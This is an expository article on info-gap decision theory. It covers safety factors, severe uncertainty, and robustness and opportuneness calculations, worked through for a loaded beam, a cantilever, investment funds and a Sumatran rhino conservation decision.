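# Info-gap robustness analysis and the choice of safety margins under severe uncertainty

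## Safety margins and uncertainty without probabilities

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options when the decision-maker has a best estimate of something important but no reliable idea of how wrong that estimate may be. It ranks options by how large an error in the estimate each can tolerate while still giving an acceptable result, without assigning a probability to any error. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed the theory out of work on the reliability of structures, and others have since applied it in fields including conservation biology and finance.

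A designer expects a bridge to carry a certain load and has to decide how much more it should be able to carry. With long records of traffic, she could work out how often the load will exceed any given level and choose the bridge's strength accordingly. For a new kind of bridge, or a familiar kind in a new place, there may be no trusted records, but she still has to choose a strength.

### Safety factors and safety margins

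Engineers usually allow for uncertainty with a safety factor, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the load its designer expects it to bear. In an example from *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006), a bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. A safety margin is the difference between the expected condition and the condition at which failure begins. If the expected load is 40 tonnes and the bridge fails at 80, the factor is 2 and the margin is 40 tonnes. A footbridge that fails at 8 tonnes under an expected load of 4 has the same factor but a margin of only 4 tonnes. Air traffic controllers use margins because they need to keep a minimum distance between aircraft.

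Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but explicit numerical safety factors are fairly recent. Hansson traces the term to a manual of applied mechanics that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Toxicologists adopted safety factors later. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1954 that the dose that did no harm to laboratory animals be divided by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as a factor of ten for the difference between animals and humans, times ten for differences among humans. For substances with severe effects, regulators have used factors as high as 5,000.

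In structural engineering, the safety factor has to cover higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error in the design. Statistics can help with the first two. The other three are mistakes in the analysis itself, and Hansson argues persuasively that nobody can accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that the same calculation is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per expected life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the mistake would be disastrous.

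Even for loads and materials, probabilities are hard to estimate at the extremes, where failures happen. A load whose standard deviation is half its average exceeds twice the average 4.2% of the time if it follows a gamma distribution and 4.4% if it follows a lognormal distribution. Engineers could not distinguish those two rates with any ordinary set of measurements. At four times the average, the rates are about 9 and 76 in 100,000, an eightfold difference. Hansson gives this sensitivity of the tails to the choice of distribution as a major reason engineers still use safety factors, even for hazards they would, in theory, prefer to treat with probabilities.

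However, a safety factor does not give the chance of failure. In toxicology, the effect of dividing a dose by 100 depends on how harm varies with dose, and at very low doses nobody knows that relationship. It also does not show which errors the factor covers. The 40-tonne bridge with a factor of 2 survives a load up to 100% higher than expected if its strength is as calculated, or a 50% shortfall in strength if the load is as expected. But if the load is a third higher and the strength a third lower, both come to about 53 tonnes and no reserve remains.

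Some engineers have concluded that the safety factor should be abandoned. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats the ratio of load and strength as a statistical distribution, since both vary. It denies that any single value of this ratio has engineering significance and proposes using the probability of failure instead. The criticism is fair where engineers have the distributions, but elsewhere the proposed replacement requires information they lack. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compare the two approaches and recommend keeping both, with probabilistic assessment most useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures.

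### Risk and uncertainty

The distinction behind this disagreement comes from economics. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar cases is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. An insurer of ten thousand houses cannot predict which will burn but can predict roughly how many, and set a premium that makes the total loss an ordinary cost. For this reason, the book's opening chapter describes a measurable uncertainty as "not in effect an uncertainty at all". True uncertainty arises when a situation is so nearly unique that nobody can assemble a group of similar cases.

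Knight also conceded that a person facing a single case tends to express an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and then regards it as they would any other probability. Defenders of probability can use this concession, since it implies that people can nearly always produce a number if pressed. But they may lack a reason to trust that number, and in particular to let a bridge or a drug dose depend on it.

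By a strict standard, almost all decisions are made under uncertainty, without known probabilities. In Hansson's view, the only clear exceptions are textbook cases with fair coins and roulette wheels; anyone who treats probabilities as known elsewhere has chosen to simplify. One of his examples is that drivers who got better brakes drove faster or braked later, and no designer could have assigned a meaningful probability to that beforehand.

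Ben-Haim's theory is meant for an extreme form of this condition, severe uncertainty, in which nobody trusts a probability distribution over the unknowns or knows how large the error in the best estimate could be. *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a real example. In December 2004 the World Health Organization reported that expert estimates of deaths in the next influenza pandemic ranged from 2 million to over 50 million, and that all of them had scientific grounds. The organization did not expect anyone to narrow the range with confidence before the pandemic arrived. Health ministries still had to decide how much antiviral medicine to stockpile.

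### Why a uniform distribution does not express ignorance

If nothing favours one value over another, an analyst can still use probabilities by treating all the possible values as equally likely. This is the principle of indifference, or principle of insufficient reason, and it gives a uniform distribution.

But the answer then depends on how one describes the unknown. Ben-Haim works through an example from John Maynard Keynes. Suppose that the density of a substance lies between 1 and 3 grams per cubic centimetre, and that nothing else is known about it. A uniform distribution over that range gives a probability of 3/4 that the density is at least 1.5. The volume of one gram is 1 divided by the density, so it lies between 1/3 and 1 cubic centimetre, and nothing else is known about it either. A density of at least 1.5 is the same event as a volume of at most 2/3, but a uniform distribution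 over volumes gives that event a probability of 1/2 instead of 3/4.

The same is true of the pandemic estimates. If the probability is spread evenly over the number of deaths from 2 to 50 million, the chance of more than 10 million is 5/6. If it is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, which is at least as natural for a quantity with so wide a range, the chance is 1/2. A ministry could choose quite different stockpiles depending on which figure it used, even though the difference would not come from anything it knows about influenza.

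Ben-Haim (2010) calls it a common error to think that the uniform distribution expresses maximum ignorance. Anyone who adopts it makes a definite claim about how often each range of values will occur. Norton (2008) reaches a similar conclusion more abstractly in *Ignorance and Indifference*. A person who is completely ignorant has no more belief in "rain or snow" than in "rain" alone or in "snow" alone. Because probabilities add, all three could have the same probability only if it were zero.

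Ben-Haim concludes from the density example that ignorance is not probabilistic, but the example shows only that a single uniform distribution is a poor default. A defender of probability can respond by using a set of distributions and representing ignorance as disagreement among them. The choice of quantity also still matters without probabilities. A density 50% above its estimate corresponds to a volume only 33% below its estimate, so anyone who measures errors must decide which quantity to use.

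### Satisficing and maximin

Decision theory's standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value, but calculating expected value requires probabilities. Two older ideas offer ways to choose without them. Info-gap theory draws on the first, and its relation to the second is disputed.

Herbert Simon, who studied decisions in organizations, used the term satisficing for looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. In the 1930s he watched two departments in Milwaukee quarrel over how to divide playground money between maintenance and supervision, although they agreed about the aims. According to economics textbooks, they should have divided the money so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return, but nobody could measure how spending affected results. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) said that one can find either the optimum for a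 simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. A satisficer takes any option d for which R(d) ≥ r_c, where R(d) is the option's performance and r_c is the requirement, meaning the worst performance that the decision-maker will accept.

The second idea is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald brought into the theory of decisions. Wald had already defined minimax decision rules in a paper of 1939, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, a biography in an online archive of the history of mathematics, and he gave a general treatment in a book of 1950. Minimax is the form for losses, where one minimizes the greatest loss; maximin is the same rule for rewards. For each option, find the worst outcome over a given set U of possible conditions u, and choose the option whose worst outcome is best:

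$$\max_{d}\ \min_{u \in U}\ R(d,u)$$

Suppose a town is comparing two flood defences at three river levels (low, middle and high). Defence A would bring net benefits of 9, 7 and 1, and defence B would bring 6, 5 and 4. Maximin selects B, whose worst result is 4, against 1 for A. If the town adds a fourth, higher level, at which A would bring −2 and B −6, maximin selects A instead. The choice therefore depends on where the list of possible levels ends, which nobody knows under severe uncertainty.

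Satisficing can leave more than one acceptable option. If the town takes the middle level as its best estimate and requires a benefit of at least 4, both defences pass, with benefits of 7 and 5, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Ben-Haim argues that because several options are usually good enough, the decision-maker can pick the one that would stay good enough under the largest error in the estimate. He calls this robust satisficing. Critics reply that it is only maximin in another form, which Ben-Haim denies.

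### The origin of info-gap theory

Ben-Haim reached this position through engineering problems. Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* lists four stages: the assay of materials, mechanical systems, a theory of mechanical reliability, and finally a general theory of decision. In a 1989 paper, he and Isaac Elishakoff used non-probabilistic models of uncertainty to study how thin shells with imperfect shapes buckle. He published *Robust Reliability in the Mechanical Sciences* in 1996 and a book on the general theory in 2001. The second edition of the 2001 book, *Info-Gap Decision Theory: Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, came out in 2006.

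In *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, Ben-Haim (2020) uses a problem from the 1996 book that shows where the name "info-gap" comes from. An engineer is designing a beam that rests on supports at both ends, and she has an estimate of how the load spreads along it. She knows the true load stays within some bounded distance of the estimate, but not what the bound is. The information gap is the difference between what she knows and what she would need to know for a fully competent design.

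The engineer cannot close the gap in her knowledge by calculation, so Ben-Haim has her ask how wrong the data and models can be before the design stops giving an adequate result. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* points out that a doctor or a fisheries manager could ask the same question. Answering it requires no estimate of the actual error. If load and strength may both be wrong by the same fraction, the 40-tonne bridge with a safety factor of 2 can tolerate an error of up to one third in each. Someone must still judge whether one third is enough, and Ben-Haim regards this as a value judgement that the analysis can inform but not replace.

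## How info-gap robustness is defined and calculated

An info-gap analysis has three components. The system model is a formula or computer program that gives the result of each option under any conditions. The requirement is the limit r_c that a satisficer applies. The info-gap model describes how the true conditions might differ from the nominal estimate, the best available value of whatever is uncertain. An option's robustness is the largest error in that estimate at which the option is still sure to meet the requirement, provided the system model is right. Ben-Haim introduces the calculation with a case simple enough to work through by hand, the beam on two supports whose load the engineer can only estimate.

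### The three components for a beam

The beam has length L. The load density φ(x), in newtons per metre, is the downward force on each metre of the beam at a distance x from the left end. Engineers measure how strongly a load bends the beam at each point by the bending moment M(x), in newton-metres. For this beam,

$$M(x)=\frac{L-x}{L}\int_0^x \varphi(u)\,u\,du+\frac{x}{L}\int_x^L \varphi(u)(L-u)\,du$$

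The two integrals in the system model add up the effects of the load to the left and right of x. If the load density is uniform along the beam, the moment is greatest in the middle, where it equals φL²/8.

The beam fails if the moment at any point exceeds a critical value M_c, which depends on the material and the cross-section. The greatest moment along the beam must therefore be no more than M_c.

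For the info-gap model, the engineer starts from her nominal estimate of the load, φ̃(x), and lets the true load differ from it by up to h at every point:

$$U(h,\tilde\varphi)=\{\varphi(x): |\varphi(x)-\tilde\varphi(x)|\le h \text{ for all } x\},\qquad h\ge 0$$

The number h is the horizon of uncertainty. If the estimate is 1,000 N/m everywhere, the set for h = 100 contains every load that stays between 900 and 1,100 N/m along the whole beam. One such load is 1,100 N/m on the left half and 900 N/m on the right. Ben-Haim (2025) stresses in *Info-Gap Robustness of a Beam with Uncertain Load* that the model allows for errors in the shape of the load, not only in its total size.

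All info-gap models have two properties, contraction and nesting, according to his lectures. Contraction means that the set at h = 0 contains only the nominal estimate, so U(0, ũ) = {ũ}. Nesting means that each set contains all the sets for smaller h, so U(h, ũ) ⊆ U(h′, ũ) if h < h′.

In an earlier paper, *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001), writing α for h, made nesting the basic axiom but listed contraction only as one of several properties that info-gap models often have. Another is translation, which means that the sets keep their size and shape when the estimate moves. The beam's sets have this property, but sets defined by percentage errors do not, because 10% of 2,000 N/m is a larger deviation than 10% of 1,000 N/m.

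The engineer knows no bound on her error, so h has no upper limit. The family therefore has no largest set, and there is a worst case only within each set, not overall.

### The formal definition

Let R(d, u) be the performance of option d when the uncertain quantity takes the value u. The robustness of d is

$$\hat h(d,r_c)=\max\left\{h\ge 0:\ \min_{u\in U(h,\tilde u)}R(d,u)\ \ge\ r_c\right\}$$

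To calculate an option's robustness, the analyst picks a value of h and finds the option's worst performance over the set U(h, ũ). If that performance is at least r_c, the option passes at this h. The robustness is the largest h at which the option passes. Where small results are good, as with bending moments or costs, the worst performance is the largest result over the set, and the option passes if that result is no more than r_c.

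An option that fails even when the estimate is exactly right does not pass at any h, and by convention its robustness is zero. The 2001 paper says that in this case no value of u could give the required result, which is too strong because the option might still succeed if the estimate was too pessimistic. The convention means that robustness cannot rank two options that both fail at the estimate, even if one fails narrowly and the other badly.

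If there are several requirements, Ben-Haim suggests calculating the robustness for each and taking the smallest. For example, if a beam can tolerate an extra 500 N/m before it breaks but only 300 N/m before it sags too far, its overall robustness is 300 N/m.

Many problems have no simple formula for ĥ, but an analyst can still calculate it numerically because the sets are nested. As h grows, the set gains members and loses none, so the worst performance never improves. The analyst can therefore find the worst performance at h = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and plot h against it. This plot is the robustness curve, which shows the robustness for every possible requirement. Finding the worst member of each set is usually the difficult part.

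### Calculating the robustness of the beam

For the beam, the search is easy even though each set contains infinitely many load shapes. In the formula for M(x), the factors that multiply the load are never negative, so extra weight anywhere on the beam increases the moment everywhere between the supports. The worst load in the set is thus the heaviest one, φ̃ + h at every point. If the estimate φ̃ is constant, the greatest moment is in the middle and equals (φ̃ + h)L²/8. Setting this equal to M_c and solving for h gives

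$$\frac{(\tilde\varphi+\hat h)L^2}{8}=M_c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat h=\frac{8M_c}{L^2}-\tilde\varphi$$

For example, a beam 4 metres long might have an estimated load of 1,000 N/m and a critical moment of 3,000 N·m. The estimated load produces a moment of 1,000 × 16/8 = 2,000 N·m. The robustness is 8 × 3,000/16 − 1,000 = 500 N/m, so the beam will hold as long as the true load nowhere differs from the estimate by more than 500 N/m. A shorter beam, a lighter estimated load or a stronger cross-section would increase the robustness.

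A deviation larger than 500 N/m does not necessarily break the beam. If the load is double the estimate on the half-metre next to one support, the deviation there is 1,000 N/m, but the greatest moment rises only to about 2,063 N·m. When the allowed deviation is slightly larger than the robustness, the set contains at least one load that would break the beam and many that would not. Robustness is cautious in this sense, because the single most damaging pattern of errors determines it.

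### Robustness and the safety factor

In terms of bending moments, the beam's safety factor is 3,000/2,000 = 1.5. Dividing the robustness by the estimated load gives

$$\frac{\hat h}{\tilde\varphi}=\frac{M_c}{\tilde\varphi L^2/8}-1=\text{safety factor}-1$$

which is 0.5 here. So the familiar factor of 1.5 can be read as a tolerated error of 50% in the load. In this simple case the info-gap calculation adds no new information about the beam, but it does state which error the margin covers.

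As with the 40-tonne bridge, the tolerated error depends on which quantities are uncertain. The bending moment grows with the square of the span between the supports, so if the load is exactly as estimated, a safety factor of 1.5 allows the span to be only 22% longer than planned. The rule that the tolerated error equals the safety factor minus one holds when the load is the only uncertain quantity and the moment is proportional to it.

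An engineer can also choose the robustness first. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Performance vs. Robustness of a Cantilever*, sets the required robustness as a fraction F of the nominal load and then solves for the thickness of the beam. F is the conventional safety factor minus one, so F = 0 corresponds to a safety factor of 1, which leaves no margin.

### How knowledge about the load changes the result

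The set used so far allows equally large errors everywhere on the beam. An engineer often knows more than that. There may be a hidden load that can only be on the left half, or the beam may stand in a flow of air that is most turbulent near the middle. Ben-Haim handles such cases with an envelope, a known function ψ(x) that gives the relative size of the possible errors at each point:

$$U(h,\tilde\varphi)=\{\varphi(x):|\varphi(x)-\tilde\varphi(x)|\le h\,\psi(x) \text{ for all } x\}$$

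For the hidden load, ψ is 1 on the left half of the beam and 0 on the right. The worst load is then 1,000 + h N/m on the left half and 1,000 N/m on the right, and the 4-metre beam reaches its critical moment when h is about 943 N/m. Knowing that the estimate is correct for the right half therefore raises the robustness of the same beam from 500 N/m to about 943 N/m.

For the turbulent flow, he uses ψ(x) = sin(πx/L), which is 1 in the middle and falls to 0 at the supports. He also gives the nominal load the same shape, φ̃ sin(πx/L), and obtains

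$$\hat h=\frac{\pi^2M_c}{L^2}-\tilde\varphi$$

In the 2025 lecture, Ben-Haim compares this formula with 8M_c/L² − φ̃ to show the value of information. He is right that if one info-gap model's sets lie inside another's, its robustness is at least as great, because the worst case over a smaller set cannot be worse. But the two formulas also assume different nominal loads, and a load that decreases towards the supports bends the beam less even without uncertainty. Calculating the remaining combinations for the 4-metre beam separates the effect of the nominal load from that of the added information.

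| Nominal load | Where errors can occur | Robustness (N/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 N/m everywhere | Equally along the beam | 500 |
| 1,000 N/m everywhere | Mostly near the middle (sine envelope) | 617 |
| 1,000 N/m everywhere | Left half only | 943 |
| Sine shape, 1,000 N/m at its peak | Equally along the beam | 689 |
| Sine shape, 1,000 N/m at its peak | Mostly near the middle (sine envelope) | 851 |

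The lighter nominal load accounts for 189 N/m of the increase from 500 to 851 N/m, and knowing where the errors can occur accounts for the other 161 N/m (the figures are rounded).

Both kinds of set allow the load to jump up and down arbitrarily fast along the beam. Sometimes the engineer knows that it cannot, for example because the load comes from waves of a certain length. Ben-Haim then writes the load as a sum of sine waves, known as a Fourier representation:

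$$\varphi(x)=\sum_{n=n_1}^{n_2}c_n\sin\frac{n\pi x}{L}$$

The nth wave has n humps between the supports, and its amplitude c_n is uncertain. The nominal load is zero, so the waves press down in some places and pull up in others. The info-gap model puts the amplitudes inside an ellipsoid of known shape and unknown size, cᵀWc ≤ h², where c is the list of amplitudes and the matrix W sets the shape. In the simplest case, the squares of the amplitudes add up to no more than h².

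The wave with the fewest humps, n₁, has by far the greatest effect, because neighbouring humps push in opposite directions and largely cancel. The moment from a wave of given amplitude falls with the square of n, and the robustness is approximately

$$\hat h\approx\frac{n_1^2\pi^2M_c}{L^2}$$

The robustness of the 4-metre beam is about 1,850 N/m if the longest wave has one hump and about 7,400 N/m if it has two. With a nominal load of zero and no restriction on shape, the robustness is 1,500 N/m. The comparison is exact only when the load is a single wave, because several waves can add up to more than h at one point, and h then no longer measures the same thing in the two models.

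The 2025 lecture adds a model for loads that may be far from the estimate in a few places but not along the whole beam. It limits the integral of the squared deviation to h². The worst deviation is then a triangle, highest in the middle of the beam, and the 4-metre beam has a robustness of about 866. This value is in newtons per square root of a metre, so it cannot be compared with a robustness of 500 N/m. A robustness value is meaningful only for the set of loads used to calculate it, and critics object that the analyst has too much freedom in choosing that set.

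### The trade-off between requirement and robustness

A robustness curve never rises as the requirement becomes more demanding. Ben-Haim notes that people sometimes call this the pessimist's theorem. If an option meets a strict requirement at some h, it also meets a looser one at that h, so loosening the requirement can never reduce the largest h at which the option meets it.

For the 4-metre beam, the curve is the straight line ĥ = M_c/2 − 1,000. If the engineer limits the moment to 2,400 N·m, the robustness is 200 N/m. At 3,000 N·m it is 500 N/m, and at 4,000 N·m it is 1,000 N/m. Each additional newton-metre she allows increases the tolerated error by 0.5 N/m. The slope of the curve is therefore the robustness gained per unit of performance given up, and on a steep curve a small relaxation of the requirement adds a lot of robustness.

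The decision-maker can look at the robustness curve before fixing the requirement. Ben-Haim expects people to alternate between checking how much robustness each requirement leaves and revising the requirement. Revising it can change the ranking of the options, because the robustness curves of two options may cross.

### Why predicted performance has zero robustness

If the limit is 2,000 N·m, the same as the moment the engineer predicts, the beam's robustness is zero. If the true load along the beam is even slightly heavier than the estimate, the moment will exceed the limit. In other problems too, robustness is usually zero when the requirement equals the performance predicted from the nominal estimate, because even a tiny error in the wrong direction causes failure. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing in his lectures.

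Zero robustness does not mean that failure is likely. With a limit of 2,000 N·m, the beam still holds under every load lighter than the estimate. Robustness is zero at this limit only if the load could be heavier than the estimate. If the load is a water tank and the engineer's estimate assumes that it is full, the true load cannot be heavier, so the beam meets the limit however large the error is.

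Ben-Haim uses zeroing to argue against optimizing performance. His example is a cantilever, a beam that sticks out from a wall. The designer wants it to be light and also wants the greatest stress in it to be low, and these aims conflict. For a given amount of material, the stress is lowest if the thickness decreases in a straight line from the wall to the free end. The greatest stress is then

$$\sigma=\frac{3\tilde\varphi L^4}{4W\theta^2}$$

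where W is now the width of the beam and θ is the area of its side view, which stands for its mass. If the designer makes this stress her limit, the robustness is zero. Ben-Haim concludes that a good design is preferable to the best one. To get a robustness of F times the nominal load, he adds the same extra thickness γ along the whole beam:

$$\gamma=\frac{2\theta}{L}\left(\sqrt{1+F}-1\right)$$

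For F = 0.5, the extra thickness is about 22% of the thickness at the wall, and the beam needs about 45% more material.

But the straight taper is also the most robust shape for any given mass, according to the same lecture notes. If the designer keeps the taper and makes it 22% thicker at every point, she gets the same robustness with only 22% more material. The original design had no robustness because the stress limit was set at the predicted stress, not because of the shape. The designer can fix this by using more material or by accepting a higher stress limit.

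An option usually has zero robustness at its own predicted performance. This zeroing is a good reason not to rely on a predicted result, but it is a weaker argument against choosing the option with the best prediction, because it usually applies to the alternatives too. To choose between two options, the decision-maker has to compare their robustness at the performance she needs, and the option with the best prediction may also be more robust there.

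### Opportuneness

Errors in an estimate can also be favourable. A load may be lighter than expected, or an investment may earn more. Info-gap theory measures this possibility with opportuneness, the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which a result much better than expected becomes possible. If r_w is this very good result, which Ben-Haim calls a windfall, the opportuneness of option d is

$$\hat\beta(d,r_w)=\min\left\{h\ge 0:\ \max_{u\in U(h,\tilde u)}R(d,u)\ \ge\ r_w\right\}$$

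Opportuneness is defined in the same way as robustness, but with the maximum and minimum exchanged. A small value is good because it means a small favourable error could be enough for the windfall. Opportuneness is zero if the nominal estimate already predicts the windfall, and infinite if no error could produce it.

Suppose an investor is comparing two funds, each with an expected profit of $10,000. At a horizon of uncertainty h, the actual profit may differ from this by up to $2,000 × h for the steady fund and $5,000 × h for the volatile fund. She needs at least $5,000 and would consider $20,000 a windfall. The steady fund has a robustness of (10,000 − 5,000)/2,000 = 2.5, compared with 1 for the volatile fund. Its opportuneness is (20,000 − 10,000)/2,000 = 5, compared with 2 for the volatile fund. The steady fund is better protected against a shortfall, but the volatile fund could reach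 the windfall at a smaller horizon of uncertainty.

The example simplifies a portfolio problem in the lecture notes, where Ben-Haim uses the past variances and covariances of the investments to set the relative size of the errors. When all the investments have the same expected return, any change to the portfolio that improves its robustness worsens its opportuneness, so he calls the two measures antagonistic.

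In other problems they are sympathetic, meaning that one change improves both. The cantilever is a case of this. If σ_c is the highest acceptable stress and σ_w is the much lower stress that would count as a windfall, then

$$\hat\beta=-\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_c}\hat h+\left(1-\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_c}\right)\tilde\varphi$$

With σ_w at half of σ_c, thickening the beam enough to add 100 N/m of robustness also lowers β̂ by 50 N/m. A thicker beam has less stress under any load, so it is further from failure and closer to the windfall.

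Opportuneness is much weaker evidence for an option than robustness, because it shows only that at least one value in a set would give the windfall, whereas robustness guarantees an acceptable result for every value in a set. In the 2001 paper, Ben-Haim expects most decision-makers to rank their options by robustness and use opportuneness only to fine-tune the choice.

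## Choosing between options with robustness curves

Each option has its own robustness curve, and a robust satisficer picks the option whose curve is highest at the requirement. If one curve is higher everywhere, the choice is the same for any requirement. If two curves cross, the better option depends on the requirement.

### Why curves cross

In the simplest case, the worst result of each option falls steadily as the horizon of uncertainty grows. Suppose option 1 has a predicted result R₁, and its worst result falls by s₁ for each unit of h. Option 2 has a prediction R₂ and falls by s₂. The worst result of option i is then R_i − s_i h, and if the requirement is no higher than the prediction, its robustness is

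$$\hat h_i=\frac{R_i-r_c}{s_i}$$

Suppose option 1 has the better prediction. If it is also less sensitive to error, its curve stays above the other one. The curves can cross only if option 1 is more sensitive, so that s₁ > s₂. They then meet at

$$h_\times=\frac{R_1-R_2}{s_1-s_2},\qquad r_\times=R_1-s_1h_\times$$

For example, suppose option 1 has a predicted outcome of 10 and loses 4 per unit of h, while option 2 has a predicted outcome of 8 and loses 2. Their robustness curves cross at a requirement of 6, where h = 1. If the decision-maker needs at least 7, the robustness is 0.75 for option 1 and 0.5 for option 2, so option 1 is preferable. If she needs only 4, the robustness is 1.5 for option 1 and 2 for option 2, so option 2 is preferable. Ben-Haim calls this switch a preference reversal. Someone who chose the option with the best prediction would take option 1 both times.

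When the requirement is strict, the method favours option 1, although it is more error-prone, because option 2 was never expected to do much better than 7 and even a small error makes it fall short. But the method favours option 1 only if the requirement is above r×, where the option's robustness is below h×. A decision-maker who wants more robustness than h× has to lower her requirement, and then option 2 is the better choice.

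*Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) considers whether to polish a hole drilled in a loaded plate. Stress concentrates at the edge of the hole. If the hole is perfectly round, the greatest stress in this example is 2.0 times the stress applied to the plate, but drilling can leave fine blemishes that may raise it a great deal. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, so the predicted factor is 2.9. The unpolished hole therefore has the lower predicted stress but larger possible errors. The robustness curves cross at a factor of 3.3, so a designer who can accept no more than 3.0 should leave the hole unpolished, and one who can accept 4.0 should polish it.

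### The Sumatran rhino

In the mid-1980s only a few small groups of Sumatran rhinos survived, and conservationists disagreed about how to save them. In a 1987 decision analysis by Maguire and colleagues, captive breeding had the highest expected value. *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) added an info-gap analysis to a simplified version of that problem.

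The three options are moving rhinos to other sites (translocation), creating a new reserve, and catching rhinos to breed them in captivity. Each row of the table lists one of four possible causes of the decline. One of these, demographic accidents, refers to chance events, such as a run of deaths or male births, that can wipe out a very small population. The last three columns give the chance that the population survives for 30 years if that row's cause is the real one.

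| Cause of decline | Probability of this cause | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0.095 |

The expected value of an option is its survival chance averaged over the four causes, weighted by their probabilities. For captive breeding this is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.195. On these numbers, captive breeding is clearly the best option.

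The numbers are rough, however, because Regan and colleagues based the probabilities on their reading of the literature and assigned the survival chances subjectively, for illustration. They also assumed that only one cause was at work, although they thought all four probably were.

The info-gap model lets every number in the table be wrong by up to the same fraction h. At h = 0.2, a survival chance estimated at 0.4 may lie anywhere from 0.32 to 0.48. The probabilities of the four causes must still add up to 1, and no number may go below 0 or above 1. The model does not assign probabilities to the errors in these numbers.

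To find the robustness of captive breeding, the analyst needs its worst expected value at each h. All its survival chances fall to (1 − h) times their estimates. The probabilities also shift towards the cause against which captive breeding works worst, which is demographic accidents. The other three causes have a combined probability of 0.5. If each shrinks by the fraction h, this frees 0.5h, exactly the amount by which the probability of demographic accidents can grow. The worst expected value is therefore

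$$(1-h)\left[0.01\times0.5(1+h)+0.19(1-h)\right]=(1-h)(0.195-0.185h)$$

where 0.19 is the part of the expected value that comes from the other three causes. Demographic accidents are the worst case for the other two options as well. The same steps give (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h) for the new reserve and (1 − h)(0.095 − 0.045h) for translocation.

The curves for captive breeding and the reserve cross at h ≈ 0.41, where 0.195 − 0.185h = 0.14 − 0.05h and both options guarantee an expected value of about 0.12. Above that h, captive breeding guarantees less than the reserve, and above h ≈ 0.71 it also guarantees less than translocation.

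Regan and colleagues report different figures, with the first crossing near h = 0.15 and the second near 0.4. The first figure cannot follow from their table and stated model, because at h = 0.15 captive breeding still guarantees 0.142, which is more than the reserve offers with no error. The ranking still reverses in the recalculation, but captive breeding stays ahead for much larger errors than the published curves suggest.

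Solving the three formulas for h gives the robustness at several requirements:

| Required expected value | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.411 | 0.413 | 0.190 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

With a requirement of 0.28, no option is good enough even if the estimates are right, and the paper suggests lowering the requirement or looking for other options. At 0.12, captive breeding is the choice in both the paper and the recalculation, though the paper warns that its robustness is low. At 0.07, the paper prefers the reserve, with a robustness of about 0.34, but on the recalculated figures the reserve and captive breeding are practically tied.

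Only errors in the probabilities of the four causes can reverse the ranking, because the factor (1 − h), which represents errors in the survival chances, is the same for all three options. At the crossing, the probability that demographic accidents are the cause has risen from 0.5 to about 0.70. The choice between captive breeding and a reserve thus depends on whether that probability could exceed about 0.70, assuming that the other causes keep their relative proportions. A rhino biologist could discuss that question much more easily than an abstract horizon of 0.41.

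The requirement is harder to justify here than for a beam, which breaks at a certain bending moment. A higher survival chance is always better for a rhino population, but a manager has no obvious reason to treat 0.069 as failure and 0.071 as success. Yet the reserve is the more robust option only if she accepts a guaranteed chance below about 0.071. Even if she never settles on a requirement, the curves show her how quickly each option gets worse as uncertainty grows.

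### What happened to the rhinos

Conservationists tried captive breeding, taking 40 rhinos from the wild between 1984 and 1996. By 1997, half of them had died and the programme had produced no calves. Regan and colleagues add that the captures substantially harmed at least some of the wild populations.

This one outcome cannot show that the robust choice was better. The table gave captive breeding a survival chance of only 0.195, so if that figure is right, the population would be lost about four times in five. If the true chance were 0.07, it would be lost 93% of the time. Losing the population would therefore favour the lower figure over the higher by a ratio of only about 1.16 to 1. The reserve, at 0.14, was also more likely to fail than to succeed.

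The paper lists five possible reasons for the failure: the analysis left out an important cause, the causes overlapped, the causes changed over time, the numbers were wrong, or the numbers were right and the rhinos were unlucky. In this model, h covers only errors in the numbers, so the failure could easily have had nothing to do with the kind of error the curves measure. The authors also wrote after the programme had failed and chose the numbers themselves, so events could not confirm their analysis as a forecast.

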